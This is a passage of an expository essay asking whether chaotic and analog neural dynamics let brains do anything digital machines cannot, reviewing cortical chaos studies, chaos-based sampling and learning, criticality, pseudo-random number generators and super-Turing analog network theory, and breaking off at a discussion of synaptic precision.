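In 1996, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky built a more realistic model of the cortex to explain why its neurons fire irregularly. A cortical neuron typically has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. If their inputs were independent, the total should be nearly constant, like the proportion of heads in thousands of coin tosses, and the neuron should fire at regular intervals. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky proposed that strong excitation and strong inhibition almost cancel, which keeps the neuron's average voltage below its threshold, so it fires only when a fluctuation carries it over. Their model was extremely chaotic. According to *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme, 2013), flipping the state of one neuron in one of two identical copies of the model made them diverge faster than exponentially.

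Jahnke and colleagues found that irregular firing isn't a sign of chaos. They proved that networks with only inhibitory connections and very fast synapses are stable, and in their simulations such networks fired just as irregularly as chaotic ones. The networks became chaotic when the researchers slowed the synapses enough or made enough of the connections excitatory.

How abruptly neurons start their spikes also affects whether a network is chaotic. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, simulated balanced networks and varied how sharply the voltage turns upwards at the start of a spike. As the onset became sharper, the networks first became more chaotic, then less, until λ fell to zero and they became stable, though networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the onset was. The firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes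 hardly changed, so those statistics alone could not distinguish the chaotic networks from the stable ones.

### One extra spike in a living cortex

A more direct approach is to disturb a real cortex slightly and see whether the disturbance spreads. London, Roth and colleagues did this in the barrel cortex of rats, which receives signals from the whiskers (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, 2010). They recorded the voltage inside single neurons and found that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in total among the neurons it connects to. They also detected a rise in the firing rate of the surrounding network after a single spike.

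If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, there would be 784 after the second step and nearly 22,000 after the third. Inhibition prevents this growth in the cortex, but the extra spikes could soon change which neurons fire and when. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. They called these fluctuations pure noise, which carries no information.

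London and colleagues argued that if the exact pattern of spikes is mostly noise, the brain can compute reliably in one of two ways. It can use a rate code, in which only the number of spikes over some period matters, or it can produce voltage jumps large and fast enough to override the noise. They found such jumps to be very rare in their recordings, so they thought a rate code more likely.

Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, studied a similar question in awake mice with newer tools. They used patterned light to make single neurons in the visual cortex fire a few extra spikes, and filmed the activity of 100 to 300 neighbours. About 15% of the neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1% fired less. Using only the other neurons' activity, a classifier correctly identified the stimulated cell from up to ten candidates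 about 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 25% for guessing. Soon after the light went off, the classifier did no better than guessing.

So a few spikes can affect a large part of the local network, and for about a tenth of a second the effect is a recognisable signal as well as a disturbance. The experiment can't show whether the signal then died out or the network scrambled it beyond recognition. Only scrambling would be chaos. Ribeiro and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the cortex operates near a critical point, where each spike causes on average about one more. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 28, but the simulated network they base this on has no inhibitory neurons, so the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing.

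### A cortex that can be rerun

A brain can't return to an earlier state, so *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) used a simulation. The model, from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, represents a small piece of the touch region of a two-week-old rat's cortex. It has 31,346 neurons with realistic branching shapes and about 36 million synapses, each of which releases transmitter at random with a probability based on experiments.

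Nolte and colleagues saved the complete state of the model and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the membrane voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they do in unrelated runs. Synaptic noise caused most of this rapid divergence. The runs diverged about as fast with only synaptic noise left on, but much more slowly with only ion-channel noise.

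This divergence alone might be noise without chaos. To separate the two, Nolte and colleagues fixed the random numbers, so that both runs had identical synaptic failures, and added a single spike to one neuron in one run. The runs still diverged rapidly, though more slowly than with noise. They eventually diverged even after a current pulse that moved most of the affected spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond. Nolte and colleagues then cut the feedback between neurons by feeding each one a recording of its earlier inputs. With the feedback cut, an extra spike caused only a small, passing disturbance. The network was therefore amplifying the small differences between runs, so the model is chaotic by the definition above.

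They then stimulated the model with spikes recorded from a rat's thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, while an experimenter moved the rat's whiskers. When they played the same spikes into the model 30 times, many neurons now fired at nearly the same moments on every trial, some with millisecond precision. The model was still chaotic, since two runs restarted from the same state during the stimulus diverged as quickly as before. But the runs became only as different as any two responses to that stimulus, and for some neurons at some moments, those responses hardly differed.

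The thalamus supplied only 7% of the connections onto neurons in the layer where its input is strongest, and less than 3% in the deepest layer. When Nolte and colleagues kept this input but replaced the response of the rest of the network with a recording of spontaneous activity, most of the reliability disappeared. The recurrent connections that amplify a stray spike also amplify the shared signal from the thalamus.

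These results support the first half of London and colleagues' argument and undermine the second. Small disturbances spread, and without a stimulus the cortex's exact spikes are largely unpredictable. But they may still be predictable when a stimulus arrives, because the variability isn't a fixed amount added to every response. London and colleagues had allowed an exception for large, fast voltage jumps, and Nolte and colleagues found that inputs arriving within a few milliseconds of one another were well suited to producing reliable spikes. This exception may be common when an animal is feeling its way around.

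*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* provides some evidence for this from recordings of real animals locating an object with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes were tied to the moment of touch, and the number of spikes per touch varied about as little as is mathematically possible. Layer 4 is the main entry point for signals from the thalamus, so it may be the most favourable place to look. The simulation was favourable too, because its thalamic spikes were identical on every trial, which would never happen in a living animal. Nolte and colleagues claim only that the cortex can use precise spike times, not that it generally does.

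Chaos and reliability can coexist because a positive λ means only that differences grow in at least one of the huge number of directions in which a network's state can change. Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown (2014), in *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks*, measured how unpredictable a chaotic network remains once the stimulus is known. For one neuron, they found 1.12 bits per unit of time (about an eighth of a second), compared with 3.67 bits for random spikes at the same average rate. For the whole network, the unpredictability was at least ten times lower than an estimate based on single neurons.

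### How much of the variability is chaos?

Even in Nolte and colleagues' model, chaos explains variability in spike timing much better than variability in spike count. Most neurons fired a similar number of spikes in each run, with far less variation than random firing at the same rate would give. The spike counts of real cortical neurons often vary about as much as random firing or more. Nolte and colleagues infer that the extra variation comes from other parts of the brain, which would mean that much of the apparent disorder in a recording is caused by unrecorded input.

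Another well-known pattern is that the fluctuations many cortical neurons share become smaller when a stimulus appears. In *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018) argue that chaos is the wrong explanation for this. They compared a chaotic network, in which the stimulus could suppress chaos, with a network that noise causes to fluctuate around a single stable state. In the stable network, a stronger stimulus brings stronger inhibition, which damps the fluctuations. This network better matched recordings from the visual cortex, both in which neurons became steadier and in how quickly they did so.

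This need not contradict Nolte and colleagues, because the two models describe different timescales. Hennequin and colleagues follow firing rates at a resolution of about 30 milliseconds and treat anything faster as noise. The exact timing of spikes could be chaotic at the faster scale while the rates stay close to a stable value.

Newer comparisons with data haven't settled whether the cortex is chaotic. Zhao and colleagues found that a random network of the 1988 kind, with g above 1, produces activity about as complex as recordings from primate motor cortex, but they note that this is a weak test. A reaching movement lasts about a second and cortical activity changes substantially every tenth of a second, so a recording contains only about ten independent snapshots, and networks with quite different wiring would look equally simple. Mato and colleagues add the theoretical point that noise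 can suppress chaos in random networks. Even if a network is sensitive to small pushes at any given moment, two copies of it that receive the same noise can converge in the long run.

The evidence is even weaker for the brain as a whole. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews studies of EEG, which records the combined activity of millions of neurons through the scalp. Some studies find signs of chaos in normal brain activity, but others show that certain kinds of noise would look the same. Only epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic. At the level of individual spikes, a cortex without outside input is probably chaotic, but the evidence depends heavily on one detailed model of a young rat's cortex. How far the chaos extends to slower and larger-scale activity is unknown.

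### Copying the trajectory or the statistics

If Heninger is right and the brain is chaotic at every scale, what that would prevent a computer from doing depends on whether the computer has to copy the brain's exact trajectory or only its statistics. The same is true of the atmosphere. Chaos limits weather forecasts to a couple of weeks, because a forecast has failed if the storm it predicted for Tuesday arrives on Thursday. It doesn't limit climate models in the same way, because they only have to get statistics right, such as how often storms come and how that changes when the sea warms.

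A simulation that had to match the spikes of a particular living brain would fail almost at once, but so would an exact biological duplicate of that brain, with every molecule in place. The duplicate's synapses would fail to transmit signals at different moments from the original's, and if Nolte and colleagues' model is a fair guide, the voltages in the two brains would have lost much of their similarity after 20 milliseconds. Nolte and colleagues accordingly describe runs with different random numbers as "equally valid". A simulation's failure to match the spikes therefore wouldn't show that digital machines in particular lack something.

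AI Impacts concludes that chaos would prevent even a superintelligence from completely predicting what a particular human brain will do. That limit may matter to someone who worries about being manipulated by a machine, but it has little to do with whether a machine can be intelligent.

It is harder to say which statistics a copy would need to match. In Engelken and colleagues' simulations, networks with blunt and sharp spikes had the same firing rates and irregularity, but neurons with sharp spikes could transmit much faster changes in their input. A modeller who used blunt spikes and matched only the rates and irregularity would lose this ability without noticing. The copy would also have to match how the network responds to changes in its input, and include anything useful that chaos itself contributes.

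Learning makes the comparison with climate less exact, because some chance events change the brain lastingly. A chance spike that leads someone to notice a face in a crowd may affect them for decades. An emulation and its original would therefore acquire different memories and habits, as identical twins do, and after some years they might disagree about many things. There is no reason to think that this would make either of them less intelligent.

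## Does chaos do anything that ordinary random numbers could not?

Even if the cortex is chaotic, the chaos could be a side effect of strong connections between neurons, like the heat of an engine. But researchers have proposed several functions for it, including recognising new smells and weighing probabilities. Testing each proposal means asking whether the system would work as well if a matched substitute replaced the chaos. The simplest substitute is usually a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random.

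Like chaotic systems, pseudorandom number generators are deterministic, and a tiny change in the seed leads to an unrelated sequence. One of the simplest chaotic rules is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part. If you write down 0 at each step when the number is below one half and 1 otherwise, you get the binary digits of the starting number. For most starting numbers these digits look like coin tosses, so a generator that produced coin tosses directly would give statistically the same sequence. A chaotic network is harder to replace because its activity has patterns across neurons and over time that independent coin tosses lack, and a fair substitute has to match whichever of those patterns matter.

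### Recognising a new smell

In the 1980s Walter Freeman recorded electrical activity in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells, in rabbits. According to AI Impacts, the bulb's activity is normally chaotic, but becomes periodic when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, with a different repeating pattern for each smell. In *How Brains Make Chaos in Order to Make Sense of the World* (1987), Christine Skarda and Freeman argued that the chaotic background stops the bulb from falling into an old pattern when a smell is new, and allows it to form a new pattern instead. They thought an animal couldn't learn new smells without chaos.

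This job doesn't seem to require chaos, because a program can compare each input with its stored patterns, treat the input as new if none is close, and then store a new pattern for it, chosen at random if necessary. The bulb may work quite differently, but it is uncertain whether the bulb is chaotic, because Freeman's recordings were a form of EEG, in which noise can look like chaos.

AI Impacts also cites an experiment in which sensory neurons from a rat's skin fired differently in response to a random input and an input generated by chaotic equations. It infers that chaos must be important, since otherwise there would be no reason for neurons to distinguish the two. But the signals may also have differed in smoothness and rhythm, and a neuron sensitive to those would respond differently to the two signals even if neither was chaotic. To isolate the effect of chaos, the experiment would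 need a random signal with the same smoothness and rhythm as the chaotic one.

### Drawing samples from probabilities

The most fully developed proposal is that chaos helps the brain handle uncertainty. Suppose you hear a rustle and glimpse a movement, and each gives you only a vague idea of where an animal is. Bayes' theorem gives the right way to combine the two clues into a probability for each direction. A network can represent these probabilities by sampling, which means it produces one direction at a time, each with a frequency in proportion to its probability.

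Terada and Toyoizumi (2024), in *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, trained a simulated network to choose each of five directions as often as an object was likely to be there. Two groups of sensory neurons gave the network unreliable evidence about the object's direction. In one example, the correct probabilities were about 68% for one direction, 29% for another, and 2% or less for each of the rest, so the network had to choose the first direction on about 68% of its time steps. The learning rule nudged neurons at random and strengthened or weakened connections according to whether the error fell. The Lyapunov exponent was negative at the start of training and became positive as the network improved.

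After training, Terada and Toyoizumi switched off the random nudges, which made the network deterministic. A slight change to its starting state then drastically changed the order of its answers but hardly affected their proportions. The network also handled situations that were missing from its training. When only one group of sensory neurons was active, it gave approximately the right probabilities for that evidence alone. With no input, it produced each direction about as often as that direction had occurred in training.

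This shows that chaos can supply the variability the task needs, but the set-up made chaos very likely to appear. A deterministic network with a constant input gives the same answer forever once it settles down. To keep giving varied answers it has to keep changing, and large random networks usually do that by being chaotic. Terada and Toyoizumi accept that a network with external noise could do even their harder task, in which each answer has to depend on the one before. They see an advantage in chaos because the same connections produce both the variability and the computation, so the network doesn't need a separate source of noise. That might matter to a brain, but a computer needs only a few lines of code to generate noise separately.

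Noise-driven models of sampling are in fact older. In the model that Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, analysed, each neuron represents a yes-or-no variable, which counts as "yes" for a short time after the neuron spikes. The neuron's voltage u represents the log-odds of "yes", so the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

At u = 0 the probability is 50%, and at u = 2 it is about 88%. The neuron fires at random at a rate that reflects this probability. Buesing and colleagues proved that if every neuron's voltage is right given what the others are doing, the network visits each combination of answers in proportion to its probability. *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks* (Pecevski, Buesing and Maass, 2011) extended the method to cases where evidence for one cause makes another less likely. *Ensembles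 of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* (Legenstein and Maass, 2014) showed that groups of noisy neurons can track probabilities that change quickly, such as the odds that an action will bring a reward.

*Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* (Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues, 2019) came closest to a direct substitution test. It compared different sources of randomness in the same sampling network by measuring how far the network's answers were from the correct distribution. The error was small when each neuron had its own pseudo-random noise. It was much larger when the neurons drew on a limited pool of independent noise sources, because neurons that shared sources tended to fluctuate together.

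Jordan and colleagues then replaced the pool with a deterministic network in which inhibition dominated, much like van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's model of the cortex. The error fell almost to the level obtained with private noise. Inhibition made the neurons' activity slightly anticorrelated, which cancelled the effect of sharing them. A few hundred such neurons could supply noise to many networks of thousands of neurons each. The substitution also worked in a network trained to generate handwritten digits.

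This is a plausible reason for a brain to use its own recurrent activity as a source of noise, since it is unclear how a brain could supply each neuron with private, well-controlled noise. A computer can easily do so, and in this experiment the deterministic network's results approached those obtained with pseudo-random numbers.

The kind of noise matters. Qi and Gong (2022), in *Fractional neural sampling as a theory of spatiotemporal probabilistic computations*, simulated a sheet of spiking neurons with a patch of activity that wandered across it, and treated the patch's position at each moment as a sample. When they tuned the network close to a transition between orderly waves and disordered firing, the patch mostly took small steps but occasionally made a long jump. Long jumps help when several likely answers are separated by unlikely ones. Ordinary Gaussian noise rarely produces a large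 step, so a sampler using it tends to get stuck on one answer.

Qi and Gong captured the patch's behaviour in an equation driven by heavy-tailed random noise, in which large values are much more common than in Gaussian noise. The equation has the same advantage when the answers are widely separated, so the advantage comes from the distribution of step sizes, which a random number generator can copy. An experimenter who replaced the patch's movements with Gaussian noise would see worse performance and might wrongly conclude that nothing could replace the network's dynamics.

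### A starting point for training

Chaos might also be useful before a network has learned anything. In *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks* (2009), David Sussillo and Larry Abbott introduced FORCE learning, which starts with a random network whose connections are strong enough to make it chaotic. The network's output feeds back into it, and the method adjusts the output weights so quickly that the output stays close to the target from the beginning. Networks that started out chaotic learned faster and more accurately than quiet ones, as long as the chaos wasn't too strong for the feedback to control.

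A network that has to produce the same waveform every time can't remain chaotic in any way that affects its output. As Terada and Toyoizumi point out, networks that start out chaotic typically aren't chaotic after training. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out how the chaos disappears in a simplified case where learning is slow and the network only has to hold a constant output. As the output grows, the feedback strengthens until it suppresses the chaos. With a connection strength g of 1.3, this happens when the output reaches 0.2 in Vaidya's units. The learning rate affects how long the output takes to reach that threshold, but doesn't change the threshold.

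At the start of training, chaos provides a large variety of signals for the output weights to combine. Fresh random noise would be a poor substitute, because signals that differ on every run can't add up to the same waveform each time. A fixed set of varied signals would be better. A bank of steady oscillators could work, for example, since any repeating waveform is a sum of sine waves. The variety in the network's own signals also comes largely from its random weights, which are chosen by a pseudo-random generator in a simulation. So chaos seems to be a convenient starting point for one family of training methods, and the finished network is no longer chaotic.

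### Better generalisation

In June 2026, Bauer, Keup and colleagues argued in *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* that chaos acts as a regulariser in networks whose neurons are either on or off. A regulariser is anything that discourages a system from fitting the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

Researchers used photographs of cars and planes to set the starting state of a random chaotic network, let the activity run for a few of the neurons' time constants, and trained a simple readout to distinguish the two. With about 4,000 training images, the readout was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chaos had quickly driven apart the responses to nearly identical images, but the responses still reflected broader similarities between images.

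The mathematics shows why roughness helps. The readout's prediction for a new image is

prediction = kᵀ (K + ΛI)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the correct labels of the training images. K records the similarity between the network's responses to each pair of training images, and k records the similarity between its response to the new image and its response to each training image. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The constant λ sets the strength of ridge regularisation, a standard method in which the experimenter adds λ to each diagonal entry of K.

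As two images get closer to identical, the similarity between their responses approaches 1 in a smooth network but only 1 − Δ in the chaotic one, where it jumps to 1 only when the images are exactly the same. Each diagonal entry of K compares an image's response with itself, so the jump adds Δ to the diagonal, the same place Λ is added. With a single training image labelled 1 and Δ = 0.2, the prediction for a near-copy is 0.8, so the readout relies a little less on that one example.

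Bauer and colleagues find that chaos has the same effect as assuming that the training labels contain random errors with variance Δ. They also tested a network with no recurrent connections, and therefore no chaos. With its ridge regularisation tuned for the best accuracy, it did exactly as well as the chaotic network. Ridge regularisation adds a constant, so in this case the substitute for chaos doesn't have to be random.

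In the same study, chaos may also be useful because it can preserve information about an input. In networks of continuous neurons, moderate chaos keeps a usable trace of the input for longer than either no chaos or strong chaos. Without chaos, activity settles into a state that no longer depends on the input, and strong chaos scrambles the input until nothing is left. Keeping a trace for longer could help a brain that has to hold information in ongoing activity, but a digital machine can store the input in memory.

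### Exploration and search

Young zebra finches learn to sing by trial and error, which requires variation in their song. Much of this variation comes from a brain region called LMAN. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, temporarily silenced LMAN with drugs, and the birds' songs immediately became much less variable. In earlier experiments, destroying LMAN in young birds stopped song development too soon and left them with abnormal songs. Jordan and colleagues mention song learning as a possible natural example of one circuit supplying variability to another.

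These experiments are good evidence that the bird needs the variability, but they don't show whether it comes from chaos or from noise. In a substitution test, researchers would silence LMAN and stimulate the neurons it normally drives with a pseudo-random pattern that had the same statistics as LMAN's normal activity. The learning circuits would also need a copy of the pattern, because they can't reinforce a successful variation without a record of what it was. If the bird then learned normally, the original source of the variability wouldn't matter.

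Reinforcement-learning programs commonly use pseudo-random numbers to choose which actions to try. Terada and Toyoizumi suggest that chaos shaped by experience might explore more efficiently than white noise by concentrating on promising variations, but they leave the comparison for future work. A fair comparison would include a program that also favours promising options when it chooses at random. Heninger and Toyoizumi both connect creativity with the brain's fluctuations, but there is even less to test there. In RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), Toyoizumi says he hopes to investigate the fluctuations that generate creative ideas next.

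Hard search problems are probably the best candidate for a task where chaos works better than noise. One common type involves setting each of many switches to +1 or −1 so that as few pairs as possible conflict. A simple method changes one switch at a time and often gets stuck at a solution that no single change improves. Noise can free it, as *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models* notes for networks that settle into stable states. Timothée Leleu and colleagues instead used chaos, in a method that keeps adjusting the target strength of the network's activity so that the network doesn't settle. According to IRCN (2022), a neuroscience research centre in Tokyo, the time this method needs to find the best solution grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

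This is a counterexample to Byrnes's remark that nobody tries to improve an algorithm by adding chaos. To show that chaos is better than random numbers here, the method would have to outperform the best noise-driven searches on the same hardware. Even that would not be evidence against digital machines, because the team ran the method on a field-programmable gate array, which is a digital chip.

Digital machines can in general run chaotic systems, but a machine with a finite number of states must eventually repeat itself. If rounding shuffles the states more or less at random, the number of steps before it repeats is roughly the square root of the number of states. A system with one 64-bit variable might repeat after about four billion steps, which a modern chip can run in seconds. A system with 100 such variables would take about 2³²⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could ever run.

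Some chaotic rules fail badly on a computer. For example, the doubling rule drops the first binary digit of the stored number at each step and typically reaches zero after fifty-odd steps. A programmer can fix this by adding a pseudo-random digit to the other end each time.

### The edge of chaos

Many theorists think that the brain works best at a critical point between order and disorder. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, explains the idea in terms of the strength of connections between neurons. If the connections are too weak, even a large input dies out before crossing the network, and if they are too strong, a small input sets off every neuron, as in a seizure. In between, an input spreads through part of the network, which can then process it. Artificial recurrent networks perform best near this critical point.

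The main evidence for criticality in the brain is that neurons fire in bursts, or avalanches, whose sizes follow a power law. Small bursts are much more common than large ones, but no size is typical. The Transmitter described the evidence as supportive but "far from definitive". Hengen and Shew (2025) are more confident in *Is Criticality a Unified Setpoint of Brain Function?*, where they analysed 140 datasets published between 2003 and 2024. They concluded that a long-running disagreement between studies came from a choice of method, not from differences between brains. They think criticality is a set point around which a healthy brain tunes itself.

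Critics doubt both the evidence and the idea that brains are so delicately balanced. *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2010) showed that simple random processes can produce apparent power laws without any critical point. One expert consulted by The Transmitter stressed that neurons have many overlapping mechanisms for staying stable, and that many different settings work well enough. Another expected the areas that first process sensory input to be nearer to criticality than those deeper in the brain. The neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan said that circuits turn down their own chaos when an animal pays attention to faint sensory input.

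People discussing criticality also tend to confuse two boundaries. One is the boundary that produces avalanches, where each spike causes one more on average. The other is the edge of chaos, where the Lyapunov exponent is zero. A network can be at one without being at the other, so even good evidence of critical avalanches wouldn't show that the brain is at the edge of chaos.

If the brain does work best near either boundary, engineers would mostly learn how strong to make connections. Programmers can set connection strengths freely in a simulated network, as Qi and Gong did to get their long jumps. So criticality may be a good design principle, but it doesn't require living neurons.

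### Heninger's claim about random number generators

Heninger doubts that a deterministic program with a random number generator could model a human well, and he and Aysja Johnson defend that doubt more fully in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). One of their arguments is that chaos occurs in many parts of the brain and in many species, and natural selection would probably have removed more of it if it weren't useful.

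There is little selection pressure against harmless traits, and chaotic activity can be compatible with reliable behaviour, so chaos could persist in the brain without being useful. Some chaos in the nervous system also looks like a by-product. For example, AI Impacts reports that the retina's response to a flickering light becomes chaotic above 15 flashes per second. At those rates, each flash arrives before the retina has finished responding to the last, and it's hard to see what the retina would gain from the chaos.

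Heninger and Johnson also argue that it may be impossible to produce human-like behaviour by sampling from a probability distribution, because the range of possible behaviour is enormous and the distribution might itself change chaotically. Suppose a trivial event can put someone in a bad mood that lasts for weeks and affects everything they do. It would be difficult to work out the right probabilities from a record of their behaviour. But a simulation that included the mechanism behind the moods wouldn't need those probabilities, since it would only have to produce a sequence of moods the person could have had. Nolte and colleagues' model of rat cortex already works this way on a small scale, using pseudo-random numbers to determine when synapses fail.

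The quality of the random numbers is also unlikely to be the weak point. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no feasible computation can distinguish its output from true randomness noticeably better than by guessing. If a simulated person were clearly more intelligent with truly random numbers than with the output of such a generator, running the simulation and marking its answers would be a feasible way to distinguish the two, so the generator would not be secure.

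Cryptographers generally assume that secure pseudo-random number generators exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, using their output can't noticeably reduce the intelligence of any system that a digital machine can feasibly simulate. Anyone who distrusts these generators can use bits from thermal noise, which many ordinary processors can supply. Heninger could still be right if neurons do something that a digital machine can't feasibly simulate, but the random number generator wouldn't be the problem.

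AI Impacts suggests that a classical computer might be unable to replicate abilities that depend on chaos amplifying quantum effects. But if this amplification only makes the brain's behaviour unpredictable, it is just another source of random numbers. To do more, the brain would have to exploit quantum coherence, as photosynthesis and some birds' magnetic sense seem to. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that the human brain does this.

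Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle whether the brain uses chaos. In 1993 Neuringer and Voss reported that people could produce sequences of responses resembling those from a simple chaotic equation, but *On Chaotic Behavior* argues that the equation isn't a convincing model of their behaviour. Terada and Toyoizumi propose a better test, in which researchers disturb a few neurons while an animal makes judgments under uncertainty. If the brain uses chaos to sample, its activity should change drastically while the judgments stay about as good, whereas the activity should be less sensitive if the brain uses noise instead. The test would help show whether the brain uses chaos, but not whether something else could replace chaos.

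To test Heninger's claim, an experiment could compare three versions of the same system. One would get its variability from a physical chaotic process, such as living tissue or an analog circuit, another from a digital simulation of that process, and the third from pseudo-random numbers with matched statistics. If all three did equally well, the source of variability wouldn't matter. If both chaotic versions beat the random numbers however closely the statistics were matched, chaos would be useful, but programmers could simulate it. Heninger's claim would gain support only if the physical version did better than the simulation and kept its lead as the simulation became more precise. The simulation would also have chaos with the right statistics, so the physical process would have to be contributing something else.

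## Can analog dynamics compute what digital machines cannot?

Random numbers can probably replace chaos, but neurons also have voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously, unlike the values in digital hardware. The strongest claim for analog dynamics is that systems that use continuous quantities can solve problems that no digital machine can solve at all.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised digital computer, the Turing machine, which follows a fixed program and never runs out of memory. It can compute anything a real digital computer can, but Turing proved that it cannot answer some precise questions. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

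### A weight with infinitely many digits

In theory, some analog networks can answer such questions. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied networks with a fixed number of units, of which about 1,000 are enough. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, cut off below 0 and above 1. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), whole-number weights make such a network equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, and fractional weights let it do whatever a Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that certain weights whose digits go on forever without repeating let it do more than a Turing machine, and that one such weight is enough.

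The extra power comes from what a weight can store. If all possible programs are numbered, there is a decimal whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. No program can calculate all its digits. A network with this number as a weight could determine whether program 50 stops by reading the 50th digit. It would repeatedly multiply the number by ten and drop the whole-number part, bringing each digit to the front in turn.

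Siegelmann and Sontag's network works in much the same way. The digits of one weight describe an infinite series of logic circuits, one for each length of input, and the network finds and runs the right one. With enough time, such a network can answer any infinite list of yes-or-no questions, but only because the weight already contains the answers. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes later work that ranks these networks by the Kolmogorov complexity of their weights, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the digits. The network's extra power therefore depends on how much information in its weights no short program could produce.

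Nobody can calculate the number in the example, so nobody could set a weight to it. Siegelmann and Sontag reply that nature may contain such numbers. A spring's stiffness, for instance, may be a number that no program can compute, but it affects how the spring moves in the long run. However, a physical constant with arbitrary digits is very unlikely to contain a useful list of answers. Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that a run of T steps depends only on roughly the first T binary digits of each weight, so a digital machine that had those digits would give the same output. At one binary digit per step, a run of 1,000 steps would need a weight accurate to one part in 10³⁰¹. The best atomic clocks are accurate to 18 or 19 decimal digits, or about 60 binary digits.

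Brains also keep changing their connections, and Cabessa and Siegelmann extended the result to networks that do this. Such a network doesn't need an infinitely precise weight, because the unlimited information can arrive gradually as the weights change. This is closer to biology, but the weights have to change in a pattern that no program could generate. If the world supplied such a pattern through the senses, a digital computer with a camera could receive it too.

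No record of what people have said or done, however long, could show that they can compute something a Turing machine can't. Any such record is finite, and a program can answer any finite set of questions by listing the answers. Only a problem with infinitely many questions can be beyond a Turing machine.

### What noise does to the extra power

Siegelmann and Sontag say that their networks tolerate small errors, but the error they can tolerate shrinks the longer the network runs. Reading each digit from their weight involves multiplying by nine, which multiplies any error by nine too. If the weight is off by one part in a million, the network can read about six digits before the error is as large as the digits themselves.

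Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that a constant level of noise, however small, reduces an analog network to the power of a finite automaton. The result holds even if the network has unlimited time and arbitrary real-valued weights, and even if its answers only have to be right somewhat more than half the time. The paper also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons.

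A noisy network's state is best described by a probability distribution. If two distributions overlap almost completely, the network will produce the same outputs from both with nearly the same probability, so it can't use the difference between them to store information. When the network's activity stays within a limited range, only a finite number of distributions can differ enough from one another to store information.

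Unlike a Turing machine, a finite automaton can't check whether the brackets in a formula match if they may be nested to any depth, because it would eventually run out of states to count with. But a real digital computer is also a finite automaton, since its memory is limited. The theorem therefore puts noisy analog networks in the same class as laptops, and both can have an astronomical number of states.

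Gaussian noise is worse because it occasionally produces a very large jump. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with this noise can't even reliably report whether a long string of 0s and 1s began with a 0. At every step there is some chance that noise moves the network to a state unrelated to its past. If each step removes 1% of the remaining difference between two histories, less than one part in 20,000 is left after 1,000 steps. People can remember their childhoods, so whatever stores those memories must make such losses extremely rare. Digital memory does this by pushing each voltage back towards one of two values.

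Noise also limits how much information a system can carry from one moment to the next. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) considers a quantity that varies between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε. The number of bits it can carry forward grows only as log(1/ε). With noise of one part in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, and reducing the noise a millionfold adds only about 20 more.

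Braverman and colleagues propose that this memory limits what any closed physical system can compute, even if it runs forever. If so, a digital machine could match the system using memory that is at most a polynomial (a fixed power, such as the square or cube) of the system's own. They prove a version of this for a class of systems with Gaussian noise. An earlier paper, *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, 2012), showed that noise can make a system's long-term statistics easier to compute even while it makes the next few moments harder to predict. This would help anyone who wants to simulate a brain's typical behaviour rather than its exact spikes.

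### How precise is a synapse?

A quantity with n distinguishable levels carries log₂(n) bits, so a dial with 16 positions carries four bits. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) made the best-known measurement of this kind in the brain, reported in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory.

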